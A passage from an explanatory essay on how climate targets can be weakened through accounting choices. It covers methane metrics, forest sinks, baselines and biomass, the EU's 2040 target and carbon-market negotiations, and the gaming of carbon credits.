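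New Zealanders could see this change because the law set a separate target for methane. In Ireland, the dispute is over the term "climate neutral". A 2021 law commits the country to a climate neutral economy by 2050 without clearly defining it. In December 2024 the Climate Change Advisory Council, which proposes Ireland's five-year carbon budgets, interpreted the term as temperature neutrality, meaning that Ireland's emissions no longer add to the warming it has already caused. On that basis the Council proposed limits of 160 million tonnes for 2031 to 2035 and, provisionally, 120 million for 2036 to 2040.

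The Council argues that because the Paris Agreement sets a temperature goal, a country's effect on temperature is a sound physical basis for its target. This argument has merit beyond helping farmers. If a country still has a sizeable herd, net zero under GWP100 requires it to remove more carbon dioxide than it emits, which would reduce its contribution to warming rather than just hold it level.

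Moriarty and Daly (2025), in *Basing Ireland's carbon budgets on temperature neutrality would undermine obligations*, reply that the agreement calls for this decline once the world has overshot 1.5°C. Methane from human activity accounts for about half a degree of present warming, which would remain if every country only held its methane emissions steady. They also accuse the Council of "grandfathering", or letting a country's past emissions determine what it may emit in future. Ireland's methane emissions per person are among the highest in the world, and the Council measured the country's extra warming only from 2021.

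A further practical objection is that the standard depends on other countries' emissions. One critic quoted in The Irish Times' *The difference between ‘net zero’ emissions and ‘temperature neutrality’* (2025) called it "essentially a moving target". Each tonne of methane causes less warming when there is already a lot of methane in the air, so if other countries cut their emissions, each Irish tonne will cause more warming. A herd that was temperature neutral may then stop being so even if it hasn't grown.

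Ireland is also bound by European Union law, which defines climate neutrality as net zero for all greenhouse gases. The Council accepts that none of the scenarios its modellers examined reaches net zero by 2050 under GWP100, so other member states would have to make up the difference. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended against temperature neutrality in October 2025. In Friends of the Earth Europe's *Open letter on the need to reduce agricultural methane pollution* (2026), 34 organisations urged the climate minister to follow the committee's advice.

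In January 2026, the minister's department said it would finish its work on the budgets by the end of March, and the annual climate action plan had to wait for that work (The Irish Times, *Climate action plan delayed for second year*, 2026). In mid-November, the plan was still not due until December (The Irish Times, *Two plans to rescue Ireland’s climate ambitions set for publication*, 2026).

In both countries, both sides accept that methane from a steady herd adds little new warming. They mainly disagree about whether a rich country with a large herd may keep the warming it already causes, which no metric can settle. Moriarty and Daly suggest exploring separate targets for long-lived and short-lived gases, which is roughly New Zealand's system. Separate targets would make the bargain easier to see, but a government could still weaken it, as New Zealand's has.

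### Which forest growth belongs to a government

Globally, forests are a larger problem than methane. Trees take up carbon partly because people plant them, protect them or let them regrow after felling. They also grow faster because there is more carbon dioxide in the air and, in some places, warming has lengthened the growing season. Scientists call this extra growth passive uptake, since it would happen even if the forest's owner did nothing.

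Global models that estimate human emissions generally leave out passive uptake, treating it as part of nature's response. National inventories, the official accounts that governments send to the United Nations, usually include it on any land a government classes as managed. The national rule is sensible because a forester can measure how much a tree has grown but can't easily separate the growth due to good management from the growth due to extra carbon dioxide. Governments also class much more forest as managed than the models do.

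Grassi and colleagues (2023) measured the gap in *Harmonising the land-use flux estimates of global models and national inventories for 2000–2020*. In the models, land use released an average of 4.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while in the national inventories it absorbed 1.9 billion. The 6.7-billion-tonne difference is well over a tenth of the world's annual greenhouse gas emissions, and most of it comes from how forests are counted. Countries with large managed forests gain the most, because they can set the carbon dioxide those forests absorb against emissions from cars and power stations.

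The gap matters for net zero because the models' projection that warming will roughly stop at net-zero carbon dioxide already assumes that forests and oceans will keep absorbing some of what people emitted earlier. A government that subtracts this passive uptake from its fossil emissions counts it twice.

Suppose the world's net emissions, as defined in climate models, start at 40 billion tonnes a year and fall by 1 billion every year, reaching zero after 40 years. If inventories also subtract 4 billion tonnes of passive uptake a year, reported net emissions reach zero after 36 years, when people are still adding 4 billion tonnes a year. If governments stopped there, they would announce net zero while the planet kept warming. To stay on the original path, they would have to keep cutting net emissions for another four years.

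In *Aligning climate scenarios to emissions inventories shifts global benchmarks*, Gidden and colleagues (2023) translated published pathways for limiting warming into the terms of national inventories. In those terms, the pathways reach net-zero carbon dioxide one to five years earlier and allow 55 to 95 billion tonnes less to be emitted before then. They also found that the passive sink may weaken later in the century, so land could become a source of emissions in the inventories by 2100 even if governments manage their forests well.

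In *Geological Net Zero and the need for disaggregated accounting for carbon sinks*, Allen and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments report passive uptake separately from removals they have caused. They would also require a tonne of carbon dioxide to be stored permanently in rock for every tonne still produced from fossil fuels. Myles Allen, the lead author, also helped devise GWP*. Together, the two proposals are easier on countries with steady herds and harder on countries with large forests, which is some evidence that both are motivated by concern about temperature rather than a preference for weak targets.

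### Australia's trees and the Kyoto baseline

Once a government has decided what to count, it can still make its target easier to meet by starting from a high baseline. The best-known example is Article 3.7 of the Kyoto Protocol. At the Kyoto conference in 1997, Australia wanted room for its emissions to grow, and it won a target of 8 per cent above its 1990 level for 2008 to 2012. In the final hours it also secured a clause on rich countries' baselines. If a country's land use and forests had been a net source of emissions in 1990, it would add its emissions from land-use change to its 1990 baseline. The clause names no country, but people soon called it the "Australia clause" because Australia gained by far the most from it.

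Australian farmers cleared a great deal of bush in 1990, but clearing had fallen sharply by the time of the conference. In the accounts that later fixed the target, the 1990 baseline was about 548 million tonnes, including roughly 130 million from clearing. The target allowed an average of 592 million tonnes a year. In 2008 to 2012, clearing produced roughly 50 million tonnes a year, which left about 542 million for everything else. Emissions from energy, industry, farming and waste could therefore grow by around 30 per cent from their 1990 level of 418 million, though the headline increase was 8 per cent.

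Without the clause, the same 8 per cent would have produced a limit of about 451 million tonnes. Emissions from land clearing during the target period would still have counted, so the rest of the economy would have had to cut its emissions by about 4 per cent instead of being allowed a large increase.

Australia had an argument for including land clearing in its baseline, since clearing releases carbon dioxide and it would be odd to count those emissions in 2010 but not in 1990. A consistent rule would count land in both years for every country, but the protocol included it in the 1990 baseline only where doing so made the baseline higher. Countries whose forests had absorbed carbon in 1990 left that absorption out of their baselines, although they could later count some forest growth towards their targets. The concession also gave Australia credit for a fall in clearing that had largely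 happened before it signed.

### Burning wood

Burning wood emits slightly more carbon dioxide than burning coal for the same heat. Yet under most carbon accounts, a power station that switches from coal to wood records zero emissions from the wood, a practice known as zero-rating. United Nations reporting rules count the carbon in the land accounts instead, when the tree is cut down. If the power station reported it as well, the same carbon would be counted twice.

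That is sound as long as somebody keeps the land accounts and has to answer for them. *Fixing a Critical Climate Accounting Error* (Searchinger et al., 2009) pointed out that binding limits had adopted only half of this system. The Kyoto Protocol set no limits for developing countries, and even rich countries didn't have to count everything that happened in their forests. The European Union's emissions trading system covered emissions from chimneys but not from forests. A company could fell an old forest, burn the wood in Europe and record a 100 per cent cut in emissions compared with coal, while the loss of the forest counted against nobody's limit. Emissions from the palm oil in Europe's fuel tanks went uncounted because of a similar gap between the fuel account and the land account.

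The uncounted emissions can be large. Searchinger and colleagues cited a modelling study of a strict global carbon limit that ignored emissions from land. In the model, energy crops replaced nearly all the world's natural forests and savannahs by 2065 and released up to 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. This is an extreme case because it assumes that governments would see this happening and not change the rule. The research group Ember estimated that Drax, a British power station that burns mostly North American wood pellets, emitted 11.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2023, none of which counts towards Britain's national total.

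Supporters of wood power reply that a new tree takes up the carbon again and that pellet makers use sawdust and thinnings that would rot anyway. Searchinger and colleagues accept that some wood does reduce emissions, such as waste wood or extra growth on poor land, but they object to scoring all wood as zero. Under their proposal, the power station would count the carbon leaving its chimney and deduct any plant growth that would not otherwise have happened. Estimating what would otherwise have happened is difficult, as it is for buyers of carbon credits. But zero-rating also relies on an estimate, because it assumes that the forest always makes up the loss.

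### Recomputing the target

A reader can test whether meeting a target depends on the counting rules by recalculating the country's emissions under another definition and checking whether it still meets the target. The baseline and the final figure must both use the new definition, or they won't be comparable.

Another imaginary country has promised to halve its net emissions in 20 years. In its baseline year it emits 77 million tonnes from fossil fuels, 10 million from land clearing and 28 million from a herd of constant size. Its forests take up 15 million, so its net emissions are 100 million. Twenty years later, fossil emissions are 39 million, the clearing has stopped and the herd's methane has fallen by a tenth. The forests still take up 15 million tonnes, of which 10 million was passive uptake in both years. The country now also burns imported wood that releases 5 million tonnes, which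 its officials count as zero.

| Counting rule | Baseline | Half of baseline | Final year | Target met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government's own | 100 | 50 | 49 | Yes |
| Methane under GWP* | 80 | 40 | 19 | Yes |
| No passive forest uptake | 110 | 55 | 59 | No |
| No land clearing in the baseline | 90 | 45 | 49 | No |
| Imported wood counted at the chimney | 100 | 50 | 54 | No |

The result in the second row is somewhat suspect because the country passes so easily. If the government had chosen GWP* at the start, it could have met its target with fossil emissions of nearly 60 million tonnes, and its total measured with GWP100 would have been 70 million. The test is therefore worth running before anyone signs as well as afterwards.

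Ireland's first carbon budget allowed 295 million tonnes for 2021 to 2025, and in July 2026 the country's Environmental Protection Agency put the provisional total at 293.9 million, only 1.1 million below the limit. Price (2026), in *Did Ireland meet Carbon Budget 1?*, noticed that the agency had reused its 2024 figure for land and forests in 2025. It had not yet estimated the effect of two storms that blew down as much timber as foresters normally fell in two and a half years. Price estimates that the lost trees could add 6 million tonnes or more, which would bring the total to about 300 million and break the budget. Irish law would then deduct the excess of about 5 million tonnes from the next budget of 200 million.

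Price's figure is rough, and timber that ends up in buildings keeps its carbon for a while. But the agency's margin was only 1.1 million tonnes, so even if Price's figure were several times too high, Ireland would still have missed its target.

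## Negotiating the target

Australia won its clause in the last hours of a conference, whereas the European Union took almost three years to settle its 2040 climate target, and the institutions involved published their positions along the way. The headline figure stayed at 90 per cent from the first official proposal to the final law, but the cut it required inside the EU shrank.

For most EU laws, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a text. The Council, where ministers from the 27 member states meet, and the elected European Parliament then amend it until they agree on the same version.

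### From the scientists' advice to the law

In June 2023 the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change, an independent panel, recommended that the EU cut its net emissions by 90 to 95 per cent from 1990 levels by 2040. Two years later, when governments were discussing whether to count carbon credits from abroad, the board advised making the whole cut inside the EU.

In February 2024, the Commission recommended a cut of 90 per cent, the bottom of the board's range. Its formal proposal in July 2025 kept that figure but allowed credits from other countries to supply up to 3 percentage points of the cut, starting in 2036. In November 2025, after overnight talks, environment ministers raised the allowance to 5 points. Bloomberg Law's *EU Nations Agree Concessions to Seal 2040 Climate Goal Deal* (2025) called the result a "climate win" that countries reached only after several concessions,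 including the larger share of credits.

Parliament adopted a similar position eight days later, with conditions on the quality of the credits, according to the timeline in Carbon Gap's *2040 target*. The two sides reached a deal overnight on 9 December. Parliament approved it in February 2026 by 413 votes to 226, with 12 abstentions. The Council followed on 5 March, and the presidents of both institutions signed the law on 11 March.

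The table expresses each position as a percentage of the EU's net emissions in 1990.

| Position | Headline cut | Credits allowed | Cut inside the EU | Emissions left inside the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Board, 2023 and 2025 | 90–95 | 0 | 90–95 | 5–10 |
| Commission's recommendation, February 2024 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Commission's proposal, July 2025 | 90 | 3 | 87 | 13 |
| Ministers, November 2025, and final law | 90 | 5 | 85 | 15 |

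### Half as much again

Moving from a 90 per cent cut to 85 per cent raises the remaining emissions by half, from 10 per cent of the 1990 level to 15, although the cut itself shrinks by only about an eighteenth. The German research institute Öko-Institut similarly calculated in *EU Climate Target 2040* that, under the Commission's earlier proposal, 3 percentage points of credits could raise net emissions in 2040 by 30 per cent. Emissions before subtracting removals would then be only 80 per cent below their 1990 level.

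The EU's net emissions in 1990 were roughly 4.7 billion tonnes, so 5 percentage points are worth about 235 million tonnes a year. The damage to the climate depends on total emissions over time. If the EU used 1 point of credits in 2036, 2 points in 2037 and so on up to 5 in 2040, its extra domestic emissions over those five years would total 15 per cent of the 1990 figure, or about 700 million tonnes. Cuts abroad would cancel these out if every credit represented a real cut.

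This is redefinition, because a tonne cut in another country now counts towards a figure that used to cover only the EU. The change is unusually open. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/667* (2026) sets the 90 per cent target in one paragraph and gives the corresponding domestic cut of 85 per cent in another. Anyone who reads the law can therefore work out the difference, which was not possible with Australia's baseline. Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, also told reporters after the ministers' deal that the domestic target was effectively 85 per cent, according to JURIST's *EU ministers strike deal on binding 2040 emissions target*.

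The law does not grant the further 5 per cent of credits that some news reports of the deal mentioned. It requires the Commission, when reviewing the law, to consider among other things whether member states may use credits for up to 5 per cent of their own "post-2030 targets and efforts". Those national targets don't exist yet, and 5 per cent of a national target need not equal 5 per cent of 1990 emissions, so adding the two allowances together to get a domestic target of 80 per cent would be wrong.

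### Who objected and what they received

Daily Sabah's *EU agrees deal on climate target to cut emissions by 90%* describes two camps among EU countries. Poland, Slovakia and Hungary thought deeper cuts would be too hard on industries already facing high energy prices, cheap Chinese imports and American tariffs. The Netherlands, Spain and Sweden wanted an ambitious target, citing extreme weather and China's lead in making green technology. Romania asked ministers to take account of its rising defence spending.

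A law of this kind needs the support of at least 15 governments representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Poland, Slovakia, Hungary and the Czech Republic voted against the November deal despite the concessions. Together they have about 14 per cent of the population, so they could not have blocked it alone. The concessions probably mattered most to governments between the two camps, which might otherwise have joined the opponents.

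Apart from the credits, the concession that did the most harm to climate policy was probably the delay to a second carbon market, ETS2. It will put a carbon price on fuel for road transport and for heating buildings, which voters notice more than a charge on steelworks. The EU postponed it from 2027 to 2028 "to win over opponents", in Daily Sabah's words. The delay removes a year of incentives to insulate houses and buy electric cars, but it doesn't change what counts as a tonne of emissions. If Europeans drive and heat as before, the extra emissions will appear in the accounts.

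The argument over ETS2 continued in 2026. In June governments and Parliament agreed to release 40 million extra permits if the ETS2 price rises above €45 a tonne, twice as many as they had planned. In July ten countries, including Italy and Poland, asked the Commission to reopen ETS2, without success. By November eight countries were warning against further delay (Euronews, *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market*, 2026).

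Many of the other concessions are only a few words long. The final law lists twenty matters that future climate proposals must reflect, among them farmers, small firms, islands, forest age and help for lorry manufacturers. The preamble mentions the need to strengthen defence, which was Romania's concern. Most of these are small concessions because they only oblige the Commission to take something into account.

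Two of these concessions could weaken the target more than the others. One concerns forests, whose carbon uptake is falling in parts of Europe. If natural removals fall well short of what the target needs, the Commission must propose a response "where appropriate", which may include lowering the 2040 target by up to the size of the shortfall. Factories and farms would then not have to make up for a burnt forest, but the carbon it released would still be in the air.

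The non-binding preamble to the compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) called for a change to the EU's main carbon market so that industry could still emit a limited amount after 2039. It also asked the Commission to consider phasing out free permits more slowly. Both ideas reappeared in a legislative proposal seven months later.

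### The carbon market proposal

The EU's main carbon market, the Emissions Trading System (ETS), covers about 40 per cent of EU emissions. Power stations, factories, airlines and shipping companies must hand in one permit, called an allowance, for each tonne they emit. The total number of permits, called the cap, falls every year by a fixed quantity, set in law as a percentage of a past level. From 2028 the rate will be 4.4 per cent, and at that pace the cap would reach zero around 2039.

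On 17 July 2026 the Commission proposed slowing the decline to 3.7 per cent a year from 2031 and 1.7 per cent from 2036. New permits would then continue into the 2040s. According to Agence Europe, the covered installations would have almost fully decarbonised by about 2048. In its *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026), the European Commission defends the change by saying that the old path went beyond what the 2040 law required.

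The proposal would also let the EU buy up to 260 million tonnes of foreign credits between 2036 and 2040. The Commission puts this at about 2 per cent of 1990 emissions. Spread evenly over five years, 260 million tonnes would be closer to 1 per cent a year, so the 2 per cent figure makes sense only if purchases build up towards 2040. A further 250 million permits would come from removing carbon dioxide within the EU and storing it permanently.

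ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026) explains that the cap would fall by 2.7 per cent a year from 2036, instead of 1.7, if good, affordable credits prove unavailable. The faster rate corresponds to a full 90 per cent cut inside the EU. The difference between the two rates, which the Commission has set out in advance, shows how large a concession the credits are to European industry.

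Hoekstra called the proposal "completely climate-law proof". The environmental group WWF estimated that it would allow 2 billion extra tonnes of emissions, and the Green politician Michael Bloss estimated about 1.4 billion, according to Dwyer (2026), in *Q&A*. Both sides can be right, because Hoekstra compared the proposal with the new law, while its critics compared it with a cap that would have reached zero by 2039.

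There is also a dispute about whether the proposal fits the new law. EUbusiness' *Commission proposal for the Emission Trading System incompatible with 2040 climate target* (2026) reports an Öko-Institut study which found that the proposal would supply up to 10 per cent more permits than projected demand. The EU would then either miss the target or need larger cuts from buildings, transport and farming. WWF commissioned the study, and its result depends on a forecast of demand, but under any fixed limit on total emissions, higher emissions in one sector require larger cuts in others.

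In early December 2026 Parliament's environment committee backed a different bargain, as EUbusiness' *MEPs want compromise on EU plan for carbon market after 2030* (2026) reports. It would cut the limit on credits from 260 million tonnes to 140 million and make the cap fall a little faster. The annual cuts to the cap between 2030 and 2040 would add up to 30.3% of the fixed past level, compared with 27% in the Commission's version and 35.5% at WWF's preferred rates. In return, industry would receive considerably more free permits.

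None of this is law yet. The committee's version still faced a rebellion on the centre-right, according to Euronews' *ETS survives key vote but still faces centre-right rebellion* (2026). Parliament must also reach agreement with governments, which the EU hopes will happen by the end of March 2027. The ETS is only one part of meeting the target. In *EU climate policy to 2040*, SWP, a German foreign policy institute, expected more than a dozen proposals to put the target into effect. Until they are complete, nobody can tell which sectors will use the remaining credits.

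### Agreement on a number without agreement on a goal

Poland and the Netherlands agreed on a figure and a list of considerations without resolving their disagreement about how fast industry should change. Manheim warns that when a committee chooses a metric as a compromise without resolving the underlying conflict, the metric and the incentives it creates may be incoherent. If the members' goals are incompatible, there may be no number that rises whenever any of them gets more of what they want.

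This criticism applies only partly to the 2040 target, because net emissions are still a physical quantity when credits are added, even if they now cover activity in more places. The twenty considerations are harder to reconcile. They include lower energy prices, more competitive industry, fair treatment of poorer regions and rapid cuts in emissions, and the law doesn't rank them, so a minister can cite them in support of a faster or a slower policy. In March 2026, the month the law passed, ten countries including Italy, Hungary and Poland reopened the same conflict over the next piece of legislation, writing to the Commission that the ETS was an "existential risk" to important industries.

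Manheim thinks structured discussion can sometimes turn conflicting aims into a coherent goal that everyone finds acceptable, even if it is nobody's favourite. But he considers using an incoherent metric for incompatible goals often worse than doing nothing. For a carbon target, a coherent compromise might be an explicit agreement that industry will decarbonise by 2045 and that taxpayers will bear part of the cost, which would force governments to admit who was paying and who was allowed to delay.

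Vague wording makes the second kind easier. Both camps could support "high-quality international credits" because one could expect strict rules and the other a plentiful supply. The law requires safeguards but leaves the detailed criteria to later legislation, and the July 2026 proposal deferred them again. Similarly, vagueness made it easier for Ireland's parliament to agree on a "climate neutral" economy in 2021, but the term's meaning still had to be settled when somebody had to calculate a carbon budget.

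### How trading votes can leave everyone worse off

Even parties that understand each other perfectly can negotiate a bad target. The political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams showed how in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973). When two legislators each support something the other wants, both can gain while a third loses. If every pair trades votes this way, each legislator also loses from other pairs' trades, and the losses can exceed the gains.

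Suppose a coalition has three parties of equal size, representing farmers, steelworkers and lorry drivers. Each wants to add two exemptions to a carbon target. An exemption benefits the party that wants it by 3 units and harms each of the other two by 2, because they suffer more warming or have to cut their own emissions more. If the parties don't trade votes, every exemption loses by two votes to one.

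The farmers and steelworkers now agree to support one exemption for each other. Each group gains 3 from its own exemption and loses 2 from its partner's, so both are better off by 1. The lorry drivers lose 4, but they can make similar deals with the farmers and with the steelworkers over the remaining exemptions.

| | Gain from own exemptions | Loss from others' exemptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
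| No trades | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One trade, for a party taking part | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| One trade, for the party left out | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| All three trades, for every party | 6 | −8 | −2 |

After all three trades, the coalition has passed six exemptions, and every party is worse off than it would have been with none. No party can avoid a loss by refusing to trade, since it would still lose 4 when the other two made their deal. The headline target has not changed, because the exempted emissions no longer count towards it.

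The parties could promise one another to pass no exemptions, but any two of them could gain by breaking the promise. If those two passed all four of their own exemptions, they would gain 2 each and the third would lose 8. A rule that makes exemptions hard to add would protect the parties better.

Whether trading does harm depends on the amounts at stake. If each exemption were worth 5 to its owner instead of 3, the three trades would leave every party 2 better off. Defenders of vote trading usually argue that it lets people give way on matters they care little about to win on those they care about most. Harm is more likely with a carbon target because many of the people who suffer from a weaker target live abroad or are too young to vote, and have no exemption to trade.

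Nobody has published a list of the votes traded over the 2040 target, so the paradox is only a possible explanation for why the target took the form it did. Delaying ETS2 and expanding credits look like concessions that vote trading produces. But a government might also have supported both on their merits, or because the package seemed better than no law.

### Giving away permits while keeping the cap

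In the United States, Congress offered regional favours with much less damage to its target. Its 1990 acid rain law limited power stations' emissions of sulphur dioxide, which damaged forests and lakes. Each station received permits, mostly free, which it could trade. The permanent cap was about 9 million tons a year, compared with the nearly 16 million tons the stations emitted in 1990.

Politicians from coal states fought for their utilities and miners. The law gave extra permits to power stations in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio and rewarded those that installed scrubbers, which let them keep burning the high-sulphur coal mined nearby. *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (Joskow and Schmalensee, 1998) describes the complicated rules that resulted. For the second phase, which began in 2000, Congress included a rule that scaled back ordinary allocations if total claims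 exceeded the cap. A senator who won more permits for one state was therefore largely taking them from others.

The bargaining over permits mostly determined who would become richer, but it also loosened the cap for a time. Congress added about half a million bonus permits a year for the first decade of the second phase, which delayed the full limit until 2010. By then emissions had fallen to a little over 5 million tons, partly because low-sulphur coal had become cheaper and later rules were stricter.

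In *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (2011), Robert Hahn and Robert Stavins explain why politicians can use permits to build support without making the policy less effective or more expensive for society. Under certain conditions, the initial distribution of permits does not affect which firms cut emissions or how much the cuts cost in total. Hahn and Stavins call this the independence property.

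Take two power stations, Ashby and Brook, that each emit 10 tonnes. The government sets a cap of 12 tonnes, so together they must cut 8. At Ashby the first tonne costs little to cut, and the cost of each further bit rises steadily:

cost of the next tonne at Ashby = a

cost of the next tonne at Brook = 3b

Here a and b are the tonnes that Ashby and Brook have already cut. Both stations can profit from a trade whenever the next tonne is cheaper to cut at one than at the other, so they trade until a = 3b. Since a + b = 8, Ashby cuts 6 tonnes, Brook cuts 2, and a permit costs 6. The cuts cost 18 at Ashby and 6 at Brook, for a total of 24.

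| Permits given to Ashby / Brook | Emissions, Ashby / Brook | Cost to Ashby after trading | Cost to Brook after trading | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 6 | 4 / 8 | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| 2 / 10 | 4 / 8 | 30 | −6 | 24 |

If Brook has more influence in parliament and receives 10 permits instead of 6, it becomes 24 richer and Ashby 24 poorer, but each station's emissions stay the same.

### When the permits do affect the outcome

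Hahn and Stavins list several conditions that can break the independence property. Trading may be expensive, so firms keep the permits they were given. If Ashby and Brook each had 6 permits and did not trade, each would cut 4 tonnes, at a total cost of 32 instead of 24. A large firm may be able to manipulate the price. Firms may be uncertain about prices, may not try to minimise their costs, or may face different regulations that discourage some of them from trading.

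Another exception occurs when future free permits depend on what a firm does now. If a steelworks receives more permits for producing more steel, the permits reward production as well as compensating the owner. This can be deliberate. The EU gives free permits to discourage firms from moving to countries without a carbon price, and a firm would have less reason to stay if it could close its factory and keep the permits. Under the July 2026 proposal, companies would also have to submit investment plans to receive free permits. Hahn and Stavins found reasonable support for independence in some of the trading schemes they examined and clear departures from it in others.

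These failures usually raise the cost of meeting the cap or change who meets it. They don't by themselves raise total emissions, because firms still can't emit more than the permits in circulation allow. But a higher cost gives industry a stronger argument for loosening the cap next time.

The cap itself can fail if politicians hand out permits before fixing the total. In the first phase of the EU's carbon market, from 2005 to 2007, each government drew up its own allocation plan, and the EU-wide cap was roughly the sum of the plans. An extra permit for a German factory could therefore raise the cap, whereas in the American scheme an extra permit for Ohio generally came from another state's share. European governments were generous to their own industries, and firms received more permits than they needed. By 2007 the permit price had fallen almost to zero.

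The December 2026 committee deal is closer to the American approach. Members accepted more free permits for industry together with a tighter cap and fewer credits, so the concession mostly affects who pays. Whether a concession also changes the total number of permits depends on where its permits come from. In the wider proposal, the 250 million permits backed by carbon removals would increase the cap, and the committee also wants industry to benefit from a separate pool of 400 million permits before 2031.

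Free permits still cost the public money. Since 2013 the EU has raised more than €270 billion by auctioning permits and given away others worth about €255 billion, according to the European Commission. Governments could have spent the €255 billion on insulating homes or compensating poorer households. A legislator who wants to protect the measure has to be willing to win votes with concessions whose cost is more visible than that of credits due in 2036.

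### Whether there would have been a target without the concessions

Lars Aagaard, the Danish minister who negotiated for the governments, said the deal met "the need for climate action while safeguarding our competitiveness and security". His side's strongest argument is that if governments had insisted on 90 per cent at home and failed to reach a majority, the EU would have had no 2040 target to enforce. An 85 per cent cut at home is still a large step up from the EU's 2030 target of 55 per cent, and the combined goal goes further than those of most other major economies.

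The votes don't show whether every concession was necessary, because both governments and Parliament voted on the finished compromise. Only four governments opposed the November deal, but others might have joined them if the limit on credits had remained at 3 points. Parliament's majority was also comfortable, but it doesn't show how many members each concession won over.

Without a deal on a 2040 target, the EU would still have had some climate policy. It already had a legal duty to reach net zero by 2050, and the existing carbon market (ETS) rules would have brought the industrial cap to zero around 2039. The agreement led to a proposal for a looser path for industry. But the existing path was also vulnerable, because Italy had called for the entire ETS to be suspended and governments could have weakened it without agreeing on a 2040 target.

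A supporter of deep cuts could reasonably have voted for the final law while opposing the fifth percentage point of credits. Free permits, money for poorer regions and even the delay to ETS2 were ways to win support without counting foreign cuts as European ones. Outsiders can't easily know whether the ministers who wanted 5 points would have accepted 3 and a larger share of the permits.

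## Allowing credits in place of cuts

If every credit the EU uses in 2040 represents a tonne of carbon dioxide really cut abroad, the 5-point concession will do the climate no harm, since a tonne has the same effect wherever it is emitted. Most of the credits that researchers have checked did not meet that standard. Each cut is measured against an estimate of what emissions would otherwise have been, and the people who make that estimate usually profit from a higher figure.

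### How a developer makes a credit

Suppose a company, the developer, wants to protect a tropical forest and sell credits for doing so. It picks a crediting programme, such as the one run by the American non-profit Verra, and follows one of the programme's methods. It forecasts that without the project, loggers would clear enough forest each year to release 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. This forecast is the baseline. The developer then hires guards, and at the end of the year satellite pictures show that clearing released only 30,000 tonnes. Some loggers moved to a neighbouring forest and released 10,000 tonnes there, an effect known as leakage. The number of credits is

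credits = baseline − (project emissions + leakage)

which here is 100,000 − (30,000 + 10,000) = 60,000. An auditor checks the developer's report, the programme enters 60,000 credits in its registry, and the developer sells them. A buyer who counts a credit towards a target has to cancel it in the registry so that nobody can use it again.

The auditor can check the pictures and the arithmetic but can't observe how much forest the loggers would have cleared without the guards. If the loggers would have released only 60,000 tonnes, the project cut emissions by 20,000 tonnes, and two-thirds of its credits represent no reduction.

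Both the seller and the buyer gain from this mistake. At €10 a credit, the inflated baseline earns the developer an extra €400,000 a year for no extra work. With only 20,000 credits to sell, the developer would have to charge €30 each to raise the same money, so the buyer also gets its credits for a third of the price. An empty credit counts towards the buyer's target as much as a real one. The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, who therefore has little reason to object. Once cuts made abroad count towards a target, people who had no part in negotiating it can game it.

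Programmes try to prevent this by requiring cuts to be additional, meaning that they would not have happened without the money from credits. A wind farm that would have made a profit anyway fails this test, however much coal it replaces. Permanence means that the carbon stays out of the air, but a forest fire can release carbon stored in trees years after the credits are sold. Double counting occurs when two parties claim the same tonne. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) point out in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* that more than half of the projects that hand out efficient cookstoves operate where other projects sell credits for protecting forests, so both may claim credits for the same unburned wood.

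### Waste gas worth more than the product

The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let developers in poorer countries, which had no emissions limits, sell credits to rich countries that had them. *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential* (Wara, 2008) describes a notorious case from the market's early years, in which nineteen factories that made a refrigerant called HCFC-22 accounted for nearly 22 per cent of the credits due by 2012. Making the refrigerant also produces a waste gas, HFC-23, which traps 11,700 times as much heat over a century as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

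A typical factory in the scheme produced about 30 grams of HFC-23, equivalent to 351 kilograms of carbon dioxide, for each kilogram of refrigerant. At €10 a credit, destroying those 30 grams earned the factory €3.51 and cost it about €0.09. The kilogram of refrigerant sold for about €1.60. A factory could earn more than twice as much from its waste as from its product, which gave it a strong reason to produce more waste.

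The CDM's board saw the danger, so it admitted only factories with at least three years of production data from 2000 to 2004 and limited the waste they could claim to 3 per cent of their refrigerant output. The chemical company DuPont, which had cut waste at its own American plant to 1.3 per cent, wanted the board to use that figure instead. The factories in the scheme reported an average of 2.99 per cent. Wara calls the evidence of gaming circumstantial, and the 2.99 per cent figure is fairly weak evidence because the board had chosen 3 per cent as a rough average of what such factories reported.

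Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found stronger evidence at two factories, which produced less HFC-23 in periods for which the rules prevented their owners from claiming credits. In 2011 the EU decided to ban industrial-gas credits from its carbon market, starting in 2013. According to *Massive climate subsidies for HFCs industry to continue*, by the campaign group EIA, China threatened to release the HFC-23 unless the EU reversed the ban and kept paying.

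Yet these credits were better than most. Probst and colleagues estimate that about 68 per cent of them represented real cuts, meaning that the factories would have released the gas without the payments. The bigger problem was overpayment. Wara cites an estimate that destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would cost about $31 million a year, while rich countries were likely to pay between €250 million and €750 million for it through credits.

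China's gas-fired power stations raised more doubt about additionality. By the end of 2007, developers had applied for credits for 17.6 of the 18.4 gigawatts of gas power that China planned to add between 2004 and 2009. Each developer argued that it would not have built its station without credits, which sounded plausible because coal was cheaper. Together, these arguments implied that China would have built almost no gas power without them, even though the government had already backed a pipeline and wanted more gas to reduce air pollution. The board reviewed projects one at a time, so it had no obvious way to reject the combined claim.

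### Credits from Russia

A separate Kyoto scheme, Joint Implementation, covered trade between countries that both had targets. A country that sold a credit for a tonne of emissions cuts could no longer count that tonne towards its own target, which should have made governments careful about approving credits that represented no real cut. But Russia's industry had shrunk so much after the Soviet Union collapsed that the country could sell credits and still meet its target easily.

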